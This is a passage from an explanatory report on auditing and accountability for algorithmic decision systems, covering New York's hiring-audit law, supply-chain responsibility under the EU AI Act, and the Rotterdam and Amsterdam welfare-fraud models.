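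| Explanation | What an inspector would find at an employer with no published audit |
|---|---|
| The law covers few tools | Recruiters regularly open low-scoring applications and advance some of them |
| Employers classify themselves out | The policy calls the score one factor of several, but recruiters rarely look past the top of the ranking |
| Enforcement is weak | The employer accepts that the law covers its tool, but has no audit or has not published it |

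The department could begin by writing to a random sample of large employers, asking each to list its hiring software and explain why the law does or does not cover it. If many of them then published audits while similar employers that received no letter did not, weak enforcement would be a large part of the problem. If most replied that the law did not apply, the department could inspect a random selection of them and compare their explanations with the software's logs to check whether the exemptions were genuine. This check would require logs of which applications recruiters opened, which some systems may not keep.

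Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the law covers few tools, more inspectors would achieve little until the council widened the definition. If employers are deciding that the law does not apply to them, a simpler test, such as whether the software scores or ranks applicants at all, would leave them less to decide. That test would also require audits of some scores that hardly influence anyone. This seems a reasonable tradeoff, because an outsider can check whether a tool produces a ranking but not how much a recruiter trusts it.

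The evidence somewhat favours the second and third explanations. Employers have strong incentives to stay silent, and the Comptroller's staff found many possible faults even among companies that had tried to comply. But neither point measures what the silent employers do, and a narrow definition could still explain why many of them are silent.

### The case for a first version

Some auditors criticise the law in detail, although they have a reason to defend it because it created much of their market. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, which sells software for these audits. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), they call the law "an important step" towards standard independent audits and a precedent for other places, but they also list its faults.

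Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In New York this can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, among others. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the exemption and limit audits to data from the past 12 months and from hiring in New York. These proposals conflict, because narrower data would leave fewer people in the smallest groups, and a ratio based on three applicants means almost nothing. Pooling several years of data for those groups alone would probably serve them better.

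Their proposal for spot checks is more convincing. They suggest that regulators thoroughly test a small random share of the audited systems, running the software together with its developers, because auditors usually have to trust the data that clients supply. The checks would have a modest cost and would discourage companies from supplying false data, since no company would know whether its system would be picked.

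The best argument for the law is that it let outsiders find these faults. Before it, nobody outside the companies could have compared 116 audits, noticed the random scores or calculated what the missing data might hide. Several of the faults could also be fixed at little expense. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, that the agency publish all audits in one place, and that old versions stay available. A council drafting such a law in 2021 could hardly have known which of these details would matter most.

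A weak audit can also do harm by reassuring people, because an applicant who reads that a tool is unbiased may be worse informed than one who reads nothing. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even where the race or sex of most applicants was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

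This is a reason to regulate what companies may say about an audit, but it does not outweigh the value of having the figures. A tougher first version of the law might have produced fewer figures. If the council had banned every tool with a ratio below 0.8, employers would have had even more reason to argue that the law did not cover them, and nobody could have contradicted them. Any future threshold would therefore work better once the city can reliably find out who uses these tools. The law also becomes harder to defend as a first version each year that the council leaves its known faults in place.

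## Suppliers, buyers and the duties divided between them

New York's law places every duty on the employer, although the vendor usually knows far more about how the software works. The vendor may also have built its product on a model that another company trained. Anyone who wants a hiring score explained may therefore need answers from three or four organisations, each of which mainly understands its own part.

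### Who can see what

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, describe systems that several organisations, linked by flows of data, produce together. Exam-monitoring software sold to universities, for example, has repackaged Amazon's facial recognition, and copywriting programs have repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3. A hiring tool might combine four parts:

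| Part | Who controls it | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | Model developer | Training data and its own tests | Which employers use the model, and for which jobs |
| Screening product | Vendor | How the product turns the model's output into a score | The model's training data, and what recruiters do with the score |
| Applications and job requirements | Employer, sometimes through a job website | Who applied and who was hired | How the product weighs each part of an application |
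| Hiring procedure | Employer | Which applications recruiters open | Whether an odd score comes from the model, the product or the data |

Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of what each party can see of the supply chain its "accountability horizon". An organisation knows the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies those deal with, but little beyond them. A proper risk assessment requires knowing how developers built a system and how customers use it, and often nobody knows both. Faults can also spread unnoticed. If a facial recognition service works badly for some groups, the products built on it will too, and the companies selling those products may find out only when something odd happens.

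Large providers also have more power than their customers. Losing one customer has little effect on a large provider, but the customer's product may not work without the provider. Providers can therefore offer take-it-or-leave-it contracts and reserve the right to change or withdraw the service.

Under data protection law, the roles set out in a contract can differ greatly from who actually has control. The law puts most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to process personal data, and fewer on a "processor", which follows the controller's instructions. According to Cobbe and colleagues, AI providers typically claim to be processors, which leaves a small customer formally in charge of technology it can neither inspect nor change. The EU's Court of Justice looks at who actually has influence, whatever the contract says, but somebody has to bring a case or persuade a regulator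 to investigate.

### Somebody else's job

Seeing further along the chain would achieve little if people at every stage thought preventing harm was someone else's job. Ruster's review also identified this barrier. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who work on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects, and found the same attitude.

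The developers placed responsibility differently depending on where they worked. One whose tools had many possible uses compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment that a customer uses to make gun barrels. An engineer who built translation demos from existing components did not take full responsibility for those components, and thought "final responsibility" lay with the client who put the service into use. A technical lead on virtual reality software for the defence industry was much closer to the users, but programme managers dealt with them, which let him "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects".

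Widder and Nafus trace this attitude partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that a programmer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but people also learn from it to ignore whatever lies outside their own part. They then have to answer questions about those things in ethics questionnaires. One team could not say on a privacy form how its data was stored, because the IT department handled that. At another company, engineers filled in the ethics assessment, although a colleague who regularly talked to customers might have known more.

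Some interviewees acted on what they saw. One had to inspect a client's videos of garment workers, who worked from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised that the "object tracking" the client wanted would be used to report workers for taking breaks. Her team gave the project low priority until the client went elsewhere. She might never have objected if somebody else had prepared the data.

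The interviews show how the 27 participants think about responsibility, but not how often harm results. The researchers found some of them through existing contacts, and all but one identified as men. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that guidelines alone will fill the gaps in responsibility between companies, while a law can assign the work to someone.

### How the AI Act divides the work

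The EU's AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a high-risk system and to the deployer that uses it:

| Duty | Who has it | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Build the system so that it automatically logs events | Provider | 12 |
| Supply instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, known risks and logs | Provider | 13 |
| Design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider | 14 |
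| Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, and keep its logs | Deployer | 26 |
| Assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use | Some deployers | 27 |
| Explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to an affected person who asks | Deployer | 86 |

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties in full. The people who oversee the system need competence, training, authority and support. The deployer is responsible for the quality of the input data only as far as it controls them. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, and tell applicants that they are subject to one.

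Article 27 applies only to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A municipality that buys a recruitment tool must therefore assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights, but an ordinary private employer that buys the same tool does not have to.

The deployer's duties depend heavily on what the provider supplies. If an employer receives only a total score, it can tell a rejected applicant that software scored her and she fell below the cut-off, but not why her score was low. Brännström and colleagues apply their test of transparency here too, suggesting that an explanation is "meaningful", as Article 86 requires, when it settles the person's legitimate questions. They offer this as a condition on the system rather than an interpretation of the law. To meet it, an employer would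 need to get the information from the vendor before any applicant asked for it. European courts have had to consider how far trade secrets limit explanations.

The logging rules also leave gaps. A deployer must keep only the logs under its control, for at least six months, and a vendor that runs the software on its own servers may hold most of the logs. The logs record what the software did, so they would not show what a recruiter and a manager said in the municipality's shortlisting meeting.

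Cobbe and colleagues criticised an early draft of the Act because a customer who used an ordinary AI service for a high-risk purpose would have become responsible for training and testing that another company had carried out, while that company would have had no duties. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, the customer still becomes the provider, but the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must also agree in writing with its provider on the information and access they will give. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models.

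The original provider can avoid the duty to cooperate by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that really wants to stay out of hiring or welfare. But a provider could easily add such a sentence to its terms of service and still earn money from customers who ignore it.

Most of this has not been tested in practice, because the EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit, according to the National Law Review. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have to meet EU safety rules, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Both dates were unchanged in early December 2026. The amending regulation cites late technical standards and delays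 in setting up national authorities as reasons for the postponement.

If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, the rules cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A municipality that buys a tool before December 2027 may therefore have to rely on its contract for several years.

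### What vendors tell public buyers

A public body has more power over a vendor before signing a contract than at almost any time after, because it can demand answers and refuse to buy. Purchasing can make the buyer what Bovens calls a forum. Many agencies have used this power poorly. Researchers sent public-records requests to 42 American agencies and found that the agencies lacked basic information about their systems, including about the data behind them.

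The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public-sector organisations, mostly American state and local governments, tries to improve on this with a standard fact sheet. The sheet has 23 open questions for vendors, covering topics such as training data, performance and intended use, and the coalition keeps a public registry of completed sheets. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined the 39 sheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025. Two researchers used a three-point scale to score how much each sheet disclosed. The team also interviewed nine people who worked for vendors and ten who worked for public agencies.

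Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 sheets received the top score for this. Twenty-two received the lowest score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one sheets gave no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Another vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy in "internal testing" but did not describe the test. None of the reported tests used a public dataset, so a buyer would have struggled to compare two products.

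The interviews suggest three reasons. Some vendors treated the sheet as advertising, and one hoped to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. Others feared that a competitor could use a public-records request to obtain anything they wrote to a government. Many built their products on other companies' models and could not find out what data had gone into those models. This last reason is direct evidence of the accountability horizon, which Cobbe and colleagues had described but not measured.

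Kuehnert and colleagues advise the coalition not to certify products based on the fact sheets alone. They recommend using the sheets to start a conversation, followed by independent audits, trials or other tests. The scores strongly support the warning, although a vendor that reports no results may still have tested its product. There is less evidence that conversation produces better information, and most of it comes from what participants said, such as an official's account of a vendor who answered imperfectly but in good faith because it "felt safe in the relationship". The study did not compare the fact sheets with what vendors disclosed later.

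A comfortable relationship with a vendor can also make officials reluctant to ask hard questions. If they write down the answers for an auditor to read later, the vendor will again worry about public-records requests.

### How every test can pass

Even complete and honest fact sheets could fail to reveal a biased result if each supplier described only its own component. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) examines this problem in hiring by reviewing earlier research and analysing the AI Act, Colorado's AI law and New York City's Local Law 144. The study did not test any hiring systems, so it shows how bias can escape notice but not how often it does.

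Their central claim is that a CV parser, a ranking model and a cut-off can each appear unbiased while the combination discriminates. They give no figures, but an example shows how this could happen. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs at a large company. One supplier's parser extracts the facts from each CV, a vendor's model identifies possible matches, and the employer's cut-off determines whose application a recruiter reads.

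One applicant has returned to work after several years of caring for her children, so she has arranged her CV by skill instead of by date. The parser cannot read it, so her application goes no further. The same happens to 99 other women. The model gives slightly higher scores to people with unbroken careers, and the employer's cut-off is just above the scores of many of the remaining women.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
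|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | 1,000 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Matching model | 500 of 1,000 | 405 of 900 | 0.90 |
| Employer's cut-off | 100 of 500 | 72 of 405 | 0.89 |
| Whole process | 100 of 1,000 | 72 of 1,000 | 0.72 |

Each party can report a ratio comfortably above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, but the ratios multiply, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.72. The vendor's test leaves out the applicant with the unreadable CV because the model never scored her.

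Knowing all these figures would still not settle who should act. If any one of the three parties removed the disparity at its own stage, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.8. Each could therefore truthfully say that either of the others could bring the process up to the threshold.

Real supply chains are messier. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that suppliers may define fairness differently, so passing one test is little evidence of passing another. They also describe a fictional vendor that buys the company behind its matching model mid-contract. The version in use now differs from the one in the fairness documents. When a recruiter notices that the tool is rejecting too many people from some groups, the vendor blames the employer's cut-off and the employer blames the model.

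They conclude that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated. This goes too far. The employer in the example could discover the disparity by counting how many men and women applied and how many of each got through, without examining any of the software. It would need the suppliers' help only to find out where the women dropped out.

But the employer would have to know which group each applicant belongs to. Many applicants do not say, and a job website that holds the information may have no duty to share it. The July amendment to the AI Act makes this check somewhat easier in Europe, because it allows deployers to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

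### What the remedies would cost

A shared log would be the most direct way to find the hundred unread CVs. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording which version of the system handled each application, the settings and cut-off used, any updates by the vendor, and any decisions staff overrode. If each supplier also reported how many people from each group entered and left its stage, the employer could fill in the table above. These records don't reveal a model's weights or training data, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to refuse to provide them.

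The main difficulties are agreeing on a common reference number for each application and protecting applicants' privacy. Six months of logs may not be enough for a discrimination case that takes years, but storing every rejected person's file for years creates its own risks. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the counts for a long time and the individual records for a shorter time.

Contracts are the obvious place to require such a log, and they can also settle in advance who must correct a fault, how quickly and at whose expense. These terms are easier to add while the buyer can still choose another vendor than after its staff depend on the product. A small council may have no real choice of vendor, as Lyu and colleagues heard in Britain. The GovAI Coalition could help by drafting the same terms for all its members, since a vendor would find it harder to refuse hundreds of customers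 than one.

A vendor can promise in a contract to name the model it uses and to give notice before replacing it, but it can't promise information that its own supplier withholds. The larger weakness is that a job applicant usually can't enforce the contract. The employer can, but it may have little interest in doing so if the software saves money and the mistakes affect people it never meets.

Fact sheets cost even less, and more specific questions would make them more useful. A sheet could replace an open question about performance with separate questions on the result, the test data, the date, the version tested and the figures for each group. Vendors would find it harder to answer these with advertising. Some of the people Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed also suggested standard entries for widely used models, so that vendors would not each have to guess at the same answers. Vendors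 could put details of their methods in a confidential annex for the buyer and its auditors. The public would then see less, but vendors now leave out many of these details altogether.

Joint liability would help the applicant most. She could claim against any of the companies responsible and leave them to divide the cost, so she would not have to prove which stage had failed. An article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reviews Cobbe and colleagues' paper and notes that the problem of many hands has already led to arguments for holding a whole enterprise liable. Companies would also have a reason to keep good logs, because one that could not show what its component did might have to pay for another company's mistake. They would not have to disclose their trade secrets unless a claim reached court, where a judge could inspect the evidence in private.

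Joint liability could fall on companies with little influence over the result, such as one that only rents out servers. Cobbe and colleagues argue that accountability should depend on what each party controls. They note that the Court of Justice does not usually hold controllers responsible for stages before or after those they influence. They also doubt that companies can share duties when they may not know of one another. Large providers could use their contracts to pass the cost of liability on to customers, and small vendors might be unable to afford insurance.

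A more workable version would make the employer and its direct vendor jointly liable to the applicant, and let them recover their losses from suppliers further up the supply chain. The employer and vendor already have a contract and can agree on what to log. The law would still have to stop powerful suppliers from excluding all such recovery claims in their standard terms. Otherwise the employer and the vendor would pay for faults in a model that neither could inspect.

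## Outside audits and live pilots

An employer that cannot inspect its supplier's model can ask an outsider to test it. The outsider can establish more if the supplier discloses more and the test is closer to everyday use. Two Dutch cities gave journalists unusual access to models the cities had built to find welfare fraud, and one city had also tried its model on real applicants.

### What an auditor can see

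*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by the auditor's access. With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and study the outputs. *White-box* access adds the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Outside-the-box* access covers the material around the model, such as the training data, source code, documentation and the developer's test results.

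An auditor with black-box access might submit 500 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex. Lower scores for the women would prove that the model treats the sexes differently, but matching scores would show only that it treated these 500 pairs equally. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model to pass it. With white-box access, the auditor could also check whether the model's internal representation of a CV contains any trace of the applicant's sex. Finding none would be stronger evidence of equal treatment than any number of matching pairs, although the methods for checking are still imperfect.

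Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that a meaningful audit requires at least black-box access, which lets an auditor query the system. The same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor who sees only the data cannot tell how the finished system behaves. Queries test the system itself, expose few trade secrets, and let an auditor use one standard test on many products. But they cannot show what the developers intended. Around 2017, for example, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes", which amplified emotional content. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had seen the formula could have asked the company to justify it years earlier.

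| Access | A claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | The model scores these two applications differently | Whether other applications would expose other faults |
| The model and its data | This characteristic lowers the score, and the training data included few people who have it | Why the developers chose it, and what staff do with the score |
| Documents and staff | The organisation knew about the fault, or never tested for it | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can also run it |

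The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because a minimum need not be sufficient. The papers differ mainly over what an audit should achieve. A regulator checking thousands of hiring tools needs a cheap standard test, but a regulator that must rule out a rare and disastrous failure needs to look inside the system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, draws on both papers and argues that an auditor's access should match the question the audit is meant to answer.

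### Inside Rotterdam's model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring recipients each year. Some investigations included home visits in which officials reportedly searched laundry and counted toothbrushes. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues explain in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* how Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, obtained and tested the model.

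The journalists sent freedom-of-information requests to governments across Europe. Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam handed over the model itself, and getting all the material took nearly two years. The city refused to release the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts of each variable instead. The journalists got their deepest access by accident, because the file containing the charts held the real records, without names, in its source code. Rotterdam said that "this should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to use it for their analysis and delete it after publication.

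They first compared the groups in the data, for example the shares of women and men whose scores put them in the top tenth. A gap there could come from sex itself or from something that goes with it, such as age. They then made two copies of the data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. If *c* stands for all of a person's other characteristics, this second test asks whether

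P(high risk | woman, *c*) = P(high risk | man, *c*).

The model was 1.25 times as likely to flag women as men when nothing else about them differed. It was more than twice as likely to flag people with poor Dutch as people with good Dutch. When the journalists changed everyone's record to describe a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they changed everyone's record to describe a single Dutch man. For parents, the two tests gave different results. Parents were over-represented among the high scores by a factor of almost 1.7, but having one child accounted for a factor of only 1.09 by itself. Most of the gap came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

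With queries alone, the journalists could have found that young people got high scores. They needed the training data to discover that it included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Yet age affected the score more than any other variable. The source code also contained a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores. Only the city's staff could say whether anyone had run it, and they confirmed that nobody had.

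The main weakness is that the city did not disclose which people in the data had broken the rules. The journalists could therefore show that the model flagged women more often, but not that it wrongly flagged them more often. If young people break the rules more, an accurate model would give them higher scores. The data was also unrepresentative, since about half the people in it had committed a violation, compared with about 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients.

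### Amsterdam's attempt to do better

Amsterdam wanted to avoid repeating such mistakes. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications an investigator should examine. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) tells the story of the project. Both accounts come from the same journalistic investigation.

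The city followed most of the usual advice. It chose a type of model whose workings people can follow, limited it to 15 characteristics, and left out sex, nationality and age. It assessed the effects on privacy and human rights, consulted academics and the firm Deloitte, and listed Smart Check in the national register.

It also had to decide what "fair" meant. Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model come to roughly the following:

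| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |

On three of these measures the model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. As in the dispute over COMPAS, no correction could equalise all the measures at once. The city chose the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

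In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year, and experts rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which organisations seldom do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men.

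To correct the model, the data scientists changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. After retraining, the gap almost disappeared. But Lighthouse Reports found that the correction had widened another gap, between full-time parents and everyone else. A spokesperson later confirmed that the city's bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

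### What the welfare recipients said

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member advisory committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Officials presented the plan in autumn 2021, and after the council criticised it, they reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The members were still not persuaded after two more meetings. In March 2022 they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". They argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate.

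This objection was to the model's purpose, so reweighting could not answer it. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because there was "too much emotion" in the group. That may be true, but the 3 per cent figure is an argument about costs and benefits, and the city could have responded on those terms. The council, which could advise on the project but not stop it, withdrew. Elected city councillors learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, after years of work on it.

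### Two accounts of the pilot

During 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model mostly led to more investigations, although the city had built it to reduce them. It was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and the model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

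The city's project overview on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives than under the old method and that the model seemed to perform better, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

The disagreement about performance is hard to resolve because the journalists' accounts differ on how the pilot worked. In the Pulitzer Center version, a caseworker reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' methodology, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If so, any claim that the model was better or worse than caseworkers depends on figures from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

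The journalists' and the city's accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose, for illustration, that 800 men and 800 women applied, and that the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and, at a rate 22 per cent higher, about 98 of the women. Even if the model treated the sexes identically, chance would produce a gap that large roughly one time in six. The journalists could therefore be right that women fared worse in the pilot, even if the city was also right to say it did not know whether the model discriminated.

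Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, which means first deciding what to presume and who has to disprove it. If the city had presumed that Smart Check was fair, a result like this might not have been enough to overturn that presumption. De Koning instead said that the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. That standard requires proof that the model is fair, which seems right for a system that can send investigators to people's homes. But nobody required the same proof for the caseworkers, although the city's own figures suggested that they were biased too.

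De Koning and others wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he was stopping the pilot. He later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. "Enormous bias" is stronger language than "inconclusive". His explanation also suggests that he stopped partly because he expected to answer to the council, which, unlike the Participation Council, could cause him political problems.

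### What the stored data could not show

Cen and Alur write that black-box audit results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to a system's behaviour in practice. This is true of a single application, since the same model will normally give the same file the same score, but not of error rates, which also depend on who applies. More than half the cases in Amsterdam's training data had deserved investigation, because they came from people already chosen for investigation. Caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of the people they dealt with. A cut-off that looked sensible on the stored cases therefore flagged too many people in the pilot.

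Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The correction may have suited one year's applications but not the next year's. Even a careful auditor would not have found such a mismatch by repeating the test on old files.

If a city investigates only the applicants whom the model or a caseworker picks out, even a pilot reveals little about errors in the other applications. Amsterdam could have avoided much of the later dispute by randomly assigning some applications to the model and the rest to caseworkers, much as Grimon and Mills randomised families in Colorado. Investigating a small random sample of all applications would also have shown what each method missed, though the city would have had to bother some people whom nobody suspected. After the pilot, it accepted this drawback for its ordinary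 checks. In *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the council, city officials planned to add random checks to find out whether bias affects enforcement.

### Testing the people as well

Cen and Alur describe a "sociotechnical audit" as one that studies how people and an algorithm interact, so that the auditor can judge the algorithm's behaviour in its social setting. Lam and colleagues carried one out on targeted advertising in 2023, measuring how users responded as well as what the algorithm delivered. An audit of only the advertisements delivered could show that two people see different ones, but not whether the difference affects them.

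Most audits of online platforms do not go this far. According to *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising to minors on TikTok, researchers mainly use either human volunteers or automated accounts that imitate users. Automated accounts are easier to control but have no reactions to measure. Diakopoulos considers data donated by real people better evidence of what users experience. Even these results may soon be out of date, because platforms keep changing.

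Smart Check would have been a good subject for a sociotechnical audit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer first checked whether each flagged application deserved investigation. Staff also received training against automation bias. The number of flags counted as wrong therefore depended on human judgement, which the city admitted was subjective. If officers trusted the model too much, they would agree with some of its mistakes, and those mistakes would be counted as correct flags. An auditor could test for this by mixing unflagged applications into the officers' work without telling them which were flagged, then comparing their verdicts on the two groups.

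### The auditor's independence

Cen and Alur distinguish auditors hired by the organisation they audit from those who are not, such as regulators, journalists and campaign groups. A hired auditor usually gets better access but has a reason to please the client. Amsterdam paid Deloitte €35,000, and Deloitte approved the project. Its approval does not prove that the payment influenced its judgement, because the city's data protection officer approved the project too. But the journalists chose their own questions, which led them to test for bias against parents.

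Casper and colleagues look to financial auditing for safeguards. American law restricts financial auditors' conflicts of interest, and a public board sets common standards for their work. New York City's hiring law also restricts auditors' conflicts of interest, but it does not require anyone to approve the auditors. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, requires independent audits every year and limits how many years in a row the same auditor may do them. *The DSA's Blind Spot* suggests that researchers can use their own tests to check the official audit reports.

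Outside auditors often have limited access to the systems they study. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (2021) notes that researchers who study advertising platforms often rely on the same features as any paying advertiser, which takes a lot of time and money. It discusses "cooperative audits", in which the platform knows about the audit and provides special access under rules that protect the auditor's independence. The danger, which Casper and colleagues describe, is that a company may prepare for a test it knows is coming.

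Lighthouse Reports made such an arrangement with Amsterdam. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists sent their code to officials, who ran it on the real data and returned only totals. The journalists write in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first arrangement of its kind. Casper and colleagues had proposed something similar for companies that fear leaks. The arrangement protects applicants well, but the auditor has to trust the organisation under audit to run the tests honestly. The journalists saw no sign of tampering, though the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Cryptographic commitments like those Kroll and colleagues describe could at least show that nobody had swapped the data between tests.

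### What happened afterwards

Diakopoulos stresses that an audit only produces information, which a forum must then understand and use. Any effect of the journalists' audit in Rotterdam is hard to trace. The city stopped using its model in 2021, after testing it and finding bias that it could not remove. The journalists published in March 2023, according to van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), yet the Pulitzer Center credits them with forcing the city to suspend the model. Rotterdam accepted the findings and said they would inform a new model, but declined to share its details.

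In a May 2024 motion, *Check de gemeentelijke check* (2024), Rotterdam city councillors stated that machine learning had wrongly selected people as possible fraudsters and had increased distrust of the government. The journalists who tested the system could not show how many of those selections were wrong, because they had no record of who had broken the rules.

In Amsterdam, the test results led to a decision, but only about the software. After spending an estimated €500,000 on Smart Check, not counting Deloitte's fee, the city dropped it and went back to caseworkers whose choices its own analysis had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025. In a register entry last changed in September 2025, it lists Smart Check as "out of use" but still describes the model as better than a member of staff at identifying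 which applications deserve investigation.

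## Disclosure and outside assessment of general-purpose models

Smart Check did one job in one city, so experts could recheck its flags and count the wrong ones. Customers use the same general-purpose model, such as one behind ChatGPT or Claude, for tasks as different as polishing emails, writing software and summarising a care assessment. The advice to judge a system by the process around it is hard to follow when one model is part of millions of processes.

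Suppose a company samples a million requests to its model. In 990,000 of them, people want an email rewritten, and the model makes a mistake in 1 per cent. In the other 10,000, social workers want a care assessment summarised, and the model makes a mistake in 20 per cent. The company could truthfully publish an overall error rate of about 1.2 per cent. A social worker who relied on that figure would expect one bad summary in 84 and get one in five. A wrong summary can also do more harm than a clumsy email, because it can lead to the wrong care plan.

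A separate error rate for each kind of use would solve this, but the developer often cannot calculate one because it may see the request without learning what anybody did with the answer. What people do with the answer lies beyond what Cobbe, Veale and Singh call the developer's "accountability horizon". Much of what outsiders can learn is about the model and the company that built it.

### Scoring what companies publish

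*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the third edition of a project that compares how much foundation model developers disclose. The researchers score each company on 100 indicators, giving one point for each indicator it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. One indicator covers the methods used to acquire training data. According to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's documentation mentions public information, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers, but the company received no point for this indicator. The answer lists broad sources without explaining, for example, how OpenAI collected the public information.

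The 13 companies' scores vary widely. IBM scored 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in the middle, scoring between 31 and 46. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but gain little from a high one.

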